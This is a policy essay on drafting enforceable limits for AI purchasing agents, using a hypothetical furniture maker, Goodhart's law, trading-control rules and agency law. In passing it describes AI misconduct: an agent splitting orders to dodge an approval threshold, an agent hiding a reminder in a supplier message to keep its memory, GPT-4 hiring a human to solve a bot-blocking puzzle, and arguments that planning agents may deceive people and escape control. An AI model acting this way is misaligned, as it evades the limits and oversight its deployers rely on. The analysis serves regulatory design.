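An enforceable limit must apply to a quantity that an inspector can observe and attribute to a named deployer. If the limit is meant to restrict an agent's ambition, the quantity should also tend to be higher for agents that try to do more. It should be hard to split between several orders, accounts or agents, and it should keep its meaning as models improve.

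Quotes do well on observation and correlation but are easy to split, and a better model may need fewer of them for the same result. Dollars have the opposite strengths. An order for $5,000 of oak commits the company to the same sum whichever model placed it, but the sum is a poor measure of how hard the agent searched. Changes in stock are hard to attribute to the agent, because stock also rises when the carpenters are on holiday.

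A proxy can produce a false alarm, where the limit stops an agent that is doing nothing excessive, or a miss, where an overambitious agent stays within the limit. The table gives rough ratings for the furniture maker's five bounds.

| Bound | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Task: timber and fittings from approved suppliers | Moderate: the agent can't use a new supplier when the usual ones run out | High: it can search without end inside the permitted task |
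| Spending: $120,000 in any seven days | Moderate: a hotel orders 200 chairs and the workshop needs more oak | High: the agent that searches hardest may spend least |
| Time: 30 days | Low: a manager can renew the agent if work remains | High: a faster agent does far more in the same 30 days |
| Autonomy: approval above $5,000 | High: many large orders are routine | Moderate: many small orders can add up to a large purchase |
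| Effects: stock worth up to $600,000 | Moderate: the price of oak rises and the same pile exceeds the limit | Moderate: the limit omits long-term contracts and price data |

None of the five would stop the agent that requests 2,400 quotes. The stock limit comes closest to addressing the concern about gathering resources, because it applies to the total no matter how the agent built it up.

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens when the agent reaches the limit. If a manager only has to look at the order, a false alarm may take five minutes, and the drafter can set the limit low. If the company faces a fine, the limit should be high enough that ordinary business rarely reaches it. A rule can set both a low and a high limit, for example by requiring a review at $100,000 and an absolute refusal at $120,000.

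### How a proxy fails under pressure

A proxy that works when the drafter chooses it may stop working once people have to comply with it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone uses it for control, an idea now known as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

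Regressional failure comes from noise. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the thing of interest plus a random error, so choosing the cases with the highest proxy also selects for large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Suppose that an agent's ambition and the error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. Agents that score three points above average on the proxy will, on average, be only 1.5 points above average in ambition. A regulator who investigates the agents with the highest spending will find many that just work for busy companies. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of measure can avoid this kind of failure entirely.

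Extremal failure occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down outside it. A drafter might choose a time limit after finding that agents running for 30 days do about three times as much as agents running for ten. But a much faster model could place a month's orders in an afternoon, and the limit would then restrict very little. *Embedded Agency* warns that such changes can come with little or no notice. Faster models make extremal failure the variant most likely to leave a rule on agents out of date.

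Causal failure happens because the rule itself changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant compare it to building so many windmills that they alter the wind. Suppose a survey finds that companies whose managers approve more orders have fewer purchasing disasters. The reason may be that careful companies check more orders and also give their agents modest goals. If a regulator then requires every company to approve more orders, managers at careless companies will click "approve" more often, but their agents will behave as before.

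In adversarial failure, someone with different aims works around the measure. An agent that needs $9,000 of walnut can avoid the approval threshold by placing two orders of $4,500. The deployer might also arrange this deliberately. That would be a form of creative compliance, which meets the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose.

Tightening a failing limit may be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the result depends on how the gap between the measure and the true goal is distributed. Harm is more likely when very large gaps are rare but not rare enough to ignore. The furniture maker should therefore look for unusual cases as well as averages. For example, an agent might place a $1 order whose small print commits the company to ten years of timber, and a lower weekly cap on order prices would make such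 deals more attractive.

### Regulating the written objective

The two purchasing agents differ most clearly in what the company told them to do, so a rule could regulate the instruction itself. A clause might read:

> The deployer shall give the agent a written objective that states a target price for each order. The deployer shall set each target at a price that at least one in four comparable quotes met in the previous three months, and shall configure the ordering system to end the search when an offer meets the target.

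This clause covers how hard the agent optimises. It names the deployer, who writes the objective, and produces a document that an inspector can read.

The second duty prevents the deployer from disguising a maximiser as a satisficer. An agent told to stop at 60% below list price has a target, but it may never find an offer that meets it. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) shows the same problem in a model of trial-and-error learning, where exploration does not settle if the satisfaction level is too high. If each quote has the same independent chance of meeting the target, the agent needs four quotes on average when that chance is one in four, and 100 when it is one in 100.

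A written objective alone would be a weak limit, because the agent may not pursue it. Thorstad cites an agent that was trained to open chests with keys but also learned to value collecting keys, and it ignored the chests in places with plenty of keys. He argues that modern language models are less prone to such errors because they understand what people mean, and reports that GPT-4o, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research. But a model's answer to a question is weaker evidence than its behaviour during a long task, and agents have broken policies written in their prompts. The clause therefore makes the target a hard limit by requiring the ordering system to end the search. The system can do this because a price is a number, but such a limit would be much harder to set for an agent told to write a persuasive advertisement.

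Real purchases also involve more than price. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) argues that a suboptimal result is not the same as a failure, and that accountability should be based on satisficing or a mixture of satisficing and optimising. But when criteria such as timeliness and quality conflict, someone must decide how to weigh them. Thresholds may also need to change as conditions do. The three-month period in the clause lets the price target follow the market, but someone would still have to set a minimum grade of oak.

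A deployer could write a modest objective for the inspector and pursue a different one in practice. American competition law deals with a similar problem in cases of attempted monopolisation. In *Spectrum Sports v. McQuillan* (1993), the US Supreme Court required proof of anticompetitive conduct, a specific intent to monopolise, and a dangerous probability of success. Unfair or predatory conduct may be enough to prove the intent, so a company can't avoid liability merely by not writing its plans down. A court could likewise infer a furniture maker's real objective from its conduct, for example if managers restarted the search whenever the agent met its target.

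The comparison also gives a reason to require harmful conduct as well as intent. Companies that compete hard often look much like companies trying to monopolise, and almost every buyer would like a lower price, so a rule based on intent alone would catch ordinary businesses. Cases that rely on inferred intent are also slow and expensive, so they would work better as a backstop against persistent evasion than as a check on 2,000 orders a year.

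### Restricting long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose regulating agents before any deployer gives them a task. Their main concern is agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to obtain rewards. If an advanced agent's objective is to maximise its reward and people sometimes withhold it, the agent has a strong incentive to remove people from the process. They argue that other agents that plan over long periods have a similar incentive to deceive people and escape control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this in sufficiently capable agents. They therefore propose that governments prohibit developers from building such agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

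The proposal addresses the planning part of ambition, which the furniture maker's caps hardly affect. A 30-day term ends the agent's authority, but it doesn't stop the agent from making plans that take a year to produce results. The proposal also doesn't depend on a deployer keeping control of an agent that can evade limits. A rule on spending or working hours would come too late for such an agent.

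Thorstad's objections apply here, since the case for a ban assumes that agents will pursue control to a dangerous degree. Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. This gives the proposal some support, because these are the agents Cohen and colleagues have in mind.

The legal difficulty is defining "long-term" and "sufficiently capable". A limit on the resources used to build a model is observable, but it becomes outdated as developers learn to get more from the same resources. It may also apply at the wrong point because, as Tarsney notes, a language model that isn't much of an agent by itself can become one when someone places it in software that turns its plans into actions. An agent platform may do this long after the developer has finished the model. *Position* (2025) suggests regulating agents by the sequences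 of actions they take autonomously, which a platform could record. These sequences are easier to observe than plans, although an agent can still divide a long one among several helpers.

A ban on the agents most capable of planning would not solve the furniture maker's problem, because an agent can request 2,400 quotes without planning beyond Friday. The ban could apply alongside limits on ordinary deployments, with different parties responsible for complying with each.

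### Grading agents on four dimensions

A regulator could instead grade agents and apply stricter rules to the higher grades. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose levels from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. Goal complexity covers the planning and trade-offs that a goal requires, and generality is the range of tasks an agent can do well.

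Their own examples show that these grades don't measure ambition. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, scores only 1 for efficacy and 2 for goal complexity, although it tries to maximize its chance of winning. A Waymo self-driving car scores 4 on both, but its task ends when the passenger arrives. The two purchasing agents would receive the same profile because they have the same tools, approvals and work.

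Goal complexity looks like the most promising measure of ambition, but it would make a poor legal limit. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating it from the length of the plans a task requires, compared with what people need for similar tasks. That would mainly measure what the agent can do. They also treat a goal with constraints as more complex than the same goal without them. An instruction to buy oak while keeping stock under $600,000 could therefore score higher than one simply to buy oak, and a cap on complexity would then penalise the company for adding a safeguard.

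The grades would work better for deciding which deployers need limits. A regulator might require a hard spending cap for any agent above a set level of efficacy and exempt an agent that only reads stock levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the dimensions still need consistent measures, and that new tools, memory or a wider deployment can change an agent's profile even if the underlying model stays the same. They see a case for regularly reassessing each deployment. For the furniture maker, a rule could require a new assessment whenever someone gives the agent another tool, since a payment card added just after a yearly review could go unassessed for months.

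They observe that limited memory makes it much harder for many language models to pursue long-term goals, which also suggests a way to restrict planning without measuring it. The furniture maker could delete the agent's working notes every 30 days and keep the order log in a separate system that the agent cannot read. An inspector could check that the notes were gone, though the agent might still have left itself a reminder in a message to a supplier.

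## Learning from pre-trade limits on trading algorithms

Since 2011, American stock-market rules have required hard limits on trading algorithms, which are programs that decide, with little or no human involvement, when to place an order, at what price or in what quantity. Like the furniture maker's agent, a trading algorithm can commit its owner to purchases faster than anyone can review them. Regulators have fined firms whose limits failed and published detailed findings on what went wrong.

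The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to check every order before it reaches a stock exchange. It adopted this requirement, Rule 15c3-5 or the Market Access Rule, in response to "naked access". An order can reach an exchange only through one of its members, usually a broker, but some brokers let customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identifier, with no checks. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) gives an example of the danger. A faulty algorithm that sent 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place $720 million of orders in two minutes.

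### An order's path through the Market Access Rule

Suppose a hedge fund trades through a broker that allows it $1 million of credit. The fund's algorithm sends an order for 10,000 shares at $20, worth $200,000. The rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) lists what the broker's controls must cover but doesn't prescribe a sequence for them. The broker must restrict access to people and accounts it has authorised, and must block orders for any security the fund may not trade.

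The system then adds the $200,000 to the fund's running total and rejects the order if the sum exceeds $1 million. An order counts as soon as the fund enters it, even if nobody has agreed to sell. Some firms asked the SEC to count only completed trades, because few orders are completed under certain strategies. The SEC refused because exposure can build too quickly. However, it let brokers discount unfilled orders using a model of how many are likely to go through. A broker that does this has to keep checking that the model is accurate.

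The limit must also hold across exchanges. A broker connected to five exchanges can give the fund $200,000 at each, but can't then move unused allowance between them. A furniture maker with two separate ordering systems could likewise split its $120,000 weekly cap into $60,000 for each.

Another check compares the order's price and size with set limits. The SEC describes a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so both would pass or fail the same credit limit, but a comparison with the market price would reveal the mistake.

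The broker must also check for duplicate orders. Several firms objected that a customer may have good reason to send the same order twice. The SEC kept the requirement but let brokers consider each customer's trading history. The furniture maker would have the same difficulty, since two identical orders for oak could result from a software fault or a busy week.

An order that fails a check must never reach the exchange. In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), SEC staff rejected "chase and cancel", in which the broker lets the order through and immediately tries to withdraw it. If an order passes and is executed, the broker's surveillance staff must receive a report immediately.

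The rule requires the broker to set an "appropriate" threshold but lets it choose the figure. SEC staff expect the broker to be able to show why it chose that figure, how the figure limits its exposure, and how it checks that the figure is still suitable. The broker may raise a limit after an order hits it, but must record the reason. In Kaplow's terms, an open standard governs the broker's choice of number, and the number then works as a precise rule for each order. A law on agents could likewise let the furniture maker choose its own cap and require it to defend that choice, which would remove the need for an official figure.

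These checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control" because, the SEC reasoned, a customer who controlled them would be policing itself. The broker can buy software from another company, but only if that company is independent of the customer, and only the broker may adjust the limits. The one exception is that a customer that is itself a registered broker can take over some regulatory checks by written contract if it knows the person behind the order better. Even then, the first broker stays responsible and can never hand over the credit limits. The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

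### The EU's more detailed list

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, covers investment firms that use trading algorithms. It specifies the controls a firm needs in more detail than the American rule does.

| Control | US Market Access Rule | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Total exposure | Credit or capital limit for each customer and for the broker | Market and credit risk limits |
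| Single orders | Price and size limits | Price limits, maximum value and maximum volume |
| Repetition | Check for duplicates | Cap on messages; automatic shut-off after a set number of repeats |
| Emergency stop | No specific requirement | Kill function for all unexecuted orders |
| Testing before launch | No specific requirement | Separate test environment; starting limits for each algorithm |
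| Yearly check | Review and chief executive's certification | Self-assessment, stress test and a report that senior management approves |

Every order an algorithm submits, changes or cancels counts toward the message cap. This cap resembles the one on quotes that would have distinguished the furniture maker's two test agents. The automatic shut-off stops the system once an algorithm has applied its strategy a number of times set by the firm. The system stays off until a designated staff member turns it back on.

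Under RTS 6, a firm may send an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Risk-management staff must first verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it. A drafter could copy this procedure for a week when a hotel orders 200 chairs and the workshop needs more oak than its cap allows.

Before launching an algorithm, a firm must limit how many securities the algorithm can trade, how many markets it can use, the positions it can build up, and the price, value and number of its orders. Each year the firm must also test its systems with twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. If the furniture maker's busiest week had 60 orders, an equivalent test would put 120 through the ordering system.

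The kill function must let a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every market. The firm must therefore be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. The function can't reverse a completed trade. An equivalent duty for a purchasing agent would require the deployer to stop the agent from placing new orders and to withdraw any that suppliers had not yet accepted.

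### Knight Capital's limits that could not stop an order

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, a program that split large orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. That code once counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and did not retest the old code.

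In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. On that server, a setting meant to start the new software instead started old code, which no longer had a working check for whether an order was complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

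While trying to fill 212 small orders, the router sent millions of orders over about 45 minutes, which produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight had limits, but they were not connected to the router. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million position limit, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. The firm's main monitoring tool showed positions only after trades. It did not display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened. Technicians then removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which caused those servers to run the old code too.

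The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in its first case under the rule, which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate check between the router and the market, for capital limits that could not block orders, and for poor procedures for installing software and handling emergencies. It also found the annual certification defective because the chief executive had certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, but not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error but still treated it as a violation. A rule for agents should therefore prescribe the exact words of the certification.

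The penalty was less than 3% of Knight's trading loss, so the loss itself gave the firm a much stronger reason to avoid such an error. A deployer whose agent mostly harms other people would lack that incentive. The furniture maker's more persistent agent mostly burdens the suppliers who answer 2,400 requests for quotes, so a penalty for exceeding a cap on quotes might have to be larger relative to the deployer's own loss.

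### Citigroup's warnings that a trader could dismiss

Citigroup's London trading business had some hard limits that worked, but it still sold about $1.4 billion of shares after a typing error. On 2 May 2022 a trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

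A pop-up showed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some concerned hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the orders. Most concerned soft blocks, which the trader overrode all at once. One soft block was a $100 million limit on the whole basket. Its warning might have revealed the mistake, but market data was missing and the message said only that the system could not find the total. The trader also clicked "OK" on a second pop-up, which did show a total, of about $196 billion.

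Citigroup's London desk had no hard limit on the value of a whole basket. Its New York desk had had one since 2013, and the FCA concluded that the same kind of block in London would have stopped every order. A hard limit can also be too high to stop a mistake. New York's was $4 billion in 2022, almost 70 times the value of the basket the trader intended, so it would have let through a mistaken order for $3 billion. London's hard limit for each stock in a basket was $2 billion, and Citigroup cut it to $250 million three days after the incident.

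Citigroup had also loosened another control in its trading system, which suspended orders for a stock if the price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic was making markets volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. A clause that lets a deployer raise a limit in an emergency should make the increase expire automatically.

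Citigroup's algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the day, which helped to contain the damage. Other automatic controls suspended most of the orders. The trader noticed the error and cancelled the rest 14 minutes after placing the order. The monitoring staff had 284 alerts about large orders and did not escalate them. A second team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. By then Citigroup had lost $48 million, and an index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4%.

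The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks and large investment firms, fined it another £33.9 million. Both amounts are after a 30% discount for settling. 11KBW (2024), a set of barristers' chambers, describes the PRA's fine as its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) covers failings from April 2018 to May 2022, and says supervisors and the firm's own auditors had repeatedly pointed out weaknesses in its controls.

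Regulators penalised Citigroup and Knight for controls that were already inadequate before each firm's trading accident. In principle they could have acted earlier, because the firms had a duty to maintain effective controls whether or not a loss occurred. In practice they imposed penalties only after an expensive public failure. A regulator of AI agents that wants to act sooner would need to test controls itself.

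The PRA also describes a 2018 incident that shows the weakness of limits on single orders. An exchange rejected a Citigroup order for 3,516,027 shares because it was worth more than €20 million. Staff split the order in two, which the exchange's limit allowed. The first part bought 2,000,000 shares with no cap on the price, while the matching sale did not go through. The purchase pushed the price up, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The Market Access Rule lets a broker apply its size limits over a short period as well as to each order. A similar check on the furniture maker's agent would catch the two $4,500 orders for walnut.

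### New EU guidance in 2026

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published a briefing on algorithmic trading for supervisors and firms on 26 February 2026. ESMA (2026) describes the guidance as non-binding, so it doesn't change the text of RTS 6. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* traces the briefing to ESMA's 2024 review of pre-trade controls, which followed the 2022 flash crash in Nordic stock markets that Citigroup's order set off.

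The briefing covers subjects that mattered in the Citigroup case. Linklaters reports that it gives guidance on hard and soft blocks and on how firms govern their controls. The law firm CMS notes in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that firms need not explain why they depart from it. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* still calls it highly consequential and says it sets out expectations under RTS 6 in far more detail.

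JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* explains that trading still counts as algorithmic when people intervene, as long as an algorithm determines any individual parameter of the order. A law on agents needs similar wording, or a deployer could escape it by having an employee click "approve" on orders that the agent had already chosen, priced and written.

### The case for less detail

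The Market Access Rule does not apply to futures contracts, which are agreements to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, and it tried to write a more detailed rule. Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), which it proposed in 2015 and revised in 2016, would have required risk controls at both trading firms and exchanges. Some firms would have had to register and keep their source code available for the CFTC to inspect. Many in the industry objected strongly, especially to the source code provisions.

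The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted three principles for futures exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruption from electronic trading. It must also put all electronic orders through pre-trade risk controls and promptly notify the CFTC of significant disruptions. The argument for this approach was that exchanges and firms had already developed their own controls, and that detailed requirements would become outdated as technology changed.

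That argument applies at least as strongly to AI agents, which change faster than trading systems. A rule that specified today's agent software in detail might be out of date within a year. But the Citigroup case shows the risk of making rules too general. British rules required suitable limits, yet the firm operated for years with a $2 billion limit on each stock and no hard limit on the basket.

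Even the CFTC's principles required exchanges to apply checks before trading. The disagreement was mostly about how much else to prescribe. For agents, the law could sensibly name the kinds of hard limit a deployer needs, including one on the combined total, and leave the deployer or gatekeeper to choose and justify the figures. The law could then remain in force when the software changed, and an inspector could still tell whether a required limit was missing.

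### What a rule for agents can borrow

The furniture maker's earlier draft clause required the company to configure its own ordering system. In the SEC's terms, this would let the customer police itself. A clause modelled on the Market Access Rule would give the job to a gatekeeper:

> The agent platform shall set a limit on the total value of the orders that the deployer's agent may place in any seven consecutive days. An order counts towards the total from the moment the agent submits it. The platform shall reject any order that would take the total over the limit, and shall do so before the order reaches a supplier. It shall also reject any order whose value it cannot establish. Only the platform may change the limit, and it shall record the reason for each change. The platform's chief executive shall certify each year that these controls comply with this clause.

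The requirement to reject orders of unknown value comes from the Citigroup case, where missing data made the basket warning useless. The clause also depends on the platform handling every order, because an agent that can email a supplier directly has the equivalent of naked access.

An agent platform may be a less careful gatekeeper than a broker. A broker bears immediate financial risk from its customers' orders, so it has its own reason to keep their limits low. If a platform earns a fee on each order, it benefits from setting high limits, unless the law makes it liable for orders above the limit. Payment networks, which can also refuse transactions, already bear some of the losses when a payment goes wrong.

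An independent gatekeeper would not have prevented the failures at Knight and Citigroup in the way the SEC imagined, because each firm was checking its own systems. A very large deployer that runs its own agent platform would be in the same position. For such companies, the drafter could require an outside audit or give the power to change limits to a department that doesn't profit from the agent's work.

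### Actions without a price

Trading controls work well partly because every order specifies a security, a quantity and whether to buy or sell, so software can calculate the order's value from a stated or current price. Most of an agent's actions have no such standard format. Suppose the furniture maker's agent emails a sawmill to say that the company will take "the usual amount" every month next year. The message could commit the company to $300,000 of timber, but it contains no figure for the platform to check.

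The other checks become harder too. Software can recognise two identical share orders, but two differently worded emails may be requests for the same delivery. An exchange provides a current price to check a share order against, but oak cut to special sizes may have no market price. A kill function also cannot recall an email that the sawmill has already read and relied on.

One solution is to restrict what the agent can do until its important actions share a format. The furniture maker could let the agent buy only through a form with fields for the product, quantity, unit price, delivery date and length of the commitment. The platform could then check the total before sending the form. This would prevent the agent from negotiating unusual deals by email, which is a real drawback, but a person could still do that. For actions such as downloading data or contacting suppliers, the platform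 could count messages, as firms do under RTS 6, though a count is a poor guide to the consequences of any one message.

### Exposure and the pursuit of profit

Suppose the hedge fund runs two algorithms, each with a $1 million limit. One stops for the day after making $1,000, while the other keeps trading as long as it predicts another cent of profit. Both comply with the Market Access Rule and RTS 6 if they stay within their limits and send no faulty orders.

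These rules control errors and financial exposure. A message cap or an automatic shut-off can restrain an algorithm that trades more often to increase profit, but neither limits how much data it can analyse before each order or requires it to accept a good-enough profit. Regulators have little reason to make algorithms accept less profit, because competition between traders tends to give investors better prices. Commodity position limits restrict how much a single trader may hold, but not how hard the trader can pursue profit within those limits.

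An algorithm that makes money can even help its owner justify a higher limit, because under RTS 6 a firm bases its risk limits partly on its capital and experience. The furniture maker would create the same effect if it set its weekly cap as a percentage of sales.

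## Drafting the task scope from the law of agency

A trading algorithm can only trade, so its controls do not have to define its job. The furniture maker's agent can write emails, compare catalogues and fill in forms, but the company's draft describes its task in seven words: "Timber and fittings, from approved suppliers only". This leaves open whether the agent may sign a year-long contract, pay extra for fast delivery or hire help. Courts have long answered such questions about human buyers under the law of agency, which determines when one person's acts bind another.

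### What a human buyer may do

American lawyers usually start from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, so its Restatement is not legislation, but courts often follow it. The person who acts is the "agent" and the person represented is the "principal". Suppose the furniture maker is the principal and its human buyer, an employee, is the agent.

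The buyer has actual authority to do something if the buyer reasonably believes, from what the company has said or done, that the company wants it done (section 2.01). Lawyers call this express authority when the company spelled the act out, as in "order oak every Monday". Section 2.02 adds authority, often called implied authority, for acts necessary or incidental to the company's objectives. Open Casebook, an online law textbook, gives the example of someone told to repair a car's brakes. That person hardly needs separate permission to use a particular wrench and can probably order the parts, but can't open a laboratory to develop new braking technology.

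Under apparent authority (section 2.03), a sawmill can hold the company to a deal if the sawmill reasonably believed that the buyer had authority and that belief is traceable to the company's own conduct. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes two cases. In one, a man with an email address at a company called Recovery Express bought scrap railcars, and his cheque for about $115,757 bounced. The court held that the address alone did not give the seller reason to think he could buy railcars for Recovery Express. In the other, from 1917, Thomas Edison's record company had privately told its agent to promise singers payment only out of a recital's revenue. The agent promised payment without that condition, and the court held the company to it because singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual limit.

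The company can also adopt an unauthorised deal afterwards, which is called ratification (section 4.01). It might do so expressly, or by knowingly keeping and using the wood. The law then treats the deal as if the buyer had been authorised from the start. Under section 3.15, the buyer may appoint a subagent only if authorised to do so, and is responsible to the company for what the subagent does. Section 8.09 requires the buyer to stay within actual authority and obey lawful instructions. A buyer who exceeds that authority may therefore bind the company to a deal with the sawmill and also have to compensate the company.

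### Software as a tool

Under the Restatement, an AI agent cannot be an agent in this sense because only a person can be one, meaning an individual, a company or another body that can hold rights and owe obligations. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, compares a program that makes contracts to a typewriter or a fax machine. An employer can sometimes avoid liability when an employee causes harm on a "frolic" unrelated to the job, but a user has no such defence when a program malfunctions. The test for actual authority would also be hard to apply to software, because it depends on what the agent reasonably believed.

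The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute that 49 US states have adopted, avoids the problem by dealing only with the contract. It uses the term "electronic agent" but treats the software as its user's tool. Under *Section 14* of the Massachusetts Legislature's version, two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody knew what they did or reviewed the terms. UETA's drafters foresaw in 1999 that software might one day act autonomously, and left it to courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

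The UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, takes a similar approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024 and published with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has no legal force until a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action according to whatever procedure the parties have agreed. If they have agreed none, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. Suppose the furniture maker's agent orders hinges at a hundred times the usual price. Under article 8, which is optional, the seller could not rely on the order if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting terms that businesses could put in their own contracts, the *ELI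 Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*.

Under either text, an order outside the company's written scope can still bind the company. This protects suppliers, who cannot read the company's internal rules. A regulator's scope clause should therefore place a duty on the deployer and penalise a breach whether or not the order is binding, rather than depend on making forbidden deals void. Article 10 of the Model Law supports this approach by providing that using an automated system does not by itself excuse anyone from the consequences of breaking a rule.

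### Writing the scope clause

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that technical ideas of an agent match some legal ideas of agency but not others. The drafter can still borrow agency law's categories without giving the software legal status. The task scope clause begins by stating a purpose.

> 1. Purpose. The deployer shall use the agent only to buy timber and fittings its workshop needs for furniture that customers have ordered or will probably order within the next eight weeks.

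This wording omits "at the lowest possible price" because that phrase would invite the agent to request 2,400 quotes a week. The eight-week period also limits how far ahead the agent may buy. "Needs" is an open standard that a court would have to apply.

> 2. Permitted acts. The agent may request quotes from approved suppliers, place orders with them through the ordering form, arrange delivery and report faulty goods.

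A purpose alone leaves too much to interpretation. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers an agent told to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months from a $100,000 investment. The instruction doesn't specify the platform, the customers or the marketing methods, so the agent has to exercise discretion. An inspector can compare a closed list of acts with the agent's log. The company could build this list from an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, which Nannini and colleagues recommend as the starting point for compliance with EU law.

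> 3. Prohibited acts. The deployer shall not permit the agent to make a commitment that continues after the delivery of a single order, borrow or lend money, buy goods for resale, add a supplier to the approved list, or change its own permissions.

Prohibitions are useful even after a closed list of permitted acts, because some acts fit a permitted description and still go too far, such as a $1 order with a ten-year commitment in its small print.

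> 4. Incidental acts. The agent may take routine steps that are strictly necessary to complete a permitted act, if they cost no more than $50 in total per order, disclose no confidential information and create no further obligation.

The Restatement covers acts that are "necessary or incidental", but this paragraph allows only necessary ones. The agent could pay a $40 unloading fee but could not open an account on a supplier's website if that meant accepting new terms of business. The stricter test will sometimes delay an order for a trivial reason.

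> 5. Delegation. The deployer shall not permit the agent to engage any person or software to do part of its work, unless the agent platform gives the helper permissions no wider than the agent's own and counts the helper's acts as the agent's.

According to Kolt, a human agent can typically appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent, or in an emergency when the agent cannot reach the principal. The clause leaves out the emergency exception because a late delivery of oak is rarely an emergency. The clause covers people as well as software because an AI agent can hire humans. Kolt cites an OpenAI test in which researchers used GPT-4 to recruit a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out.

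> 6. Unclear cases. The deployer shall configure the ordering system to hold any act that the system cannot match to paragraph 2 or 4, until a person the deployer has named approves the act. Approval after the act does not cure a breach.

A human agent must interpret instructions reasonably and must sometimes ask the principal to clarify them. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principal's goals, so that they ask more often. That would help, but paragraph 6 is a hard limit that applies even when the agent sees no reason to ask. The last sentence removes ratification, which in agency law lets a principal waive a limit that exists for its own protection. Here the principal is the regulated company, which could otherwise excuse every breach by approving it later.

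### Three test cases

Suppose a sawmill offers 12% off oak if the company agrees to buy $4,500 of it, at list price, every month for a year. The discount would save $6,480 on $54,000 of oak. A human buyer might reasonably think the company wanted the deal, and each month's order is below the $5,000 approval threshold. Paragraph 3 forbids the agent to accept because the commitment continues after the first delivery. A manager can still sign the contract, so the company loses the discount only if no manager has time to review the offer.

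A rebate is a harder case. If the sawmill promises 12% back once the year's orders pass $50,000, the company has committed to nothing, and paragraph 3 does not apply. But the agent has a reason to buy more oak as orders approach that total. Only the purpose in paragraph 1 limits those purchases, and the dispute would be about how much oak the workshop needed.

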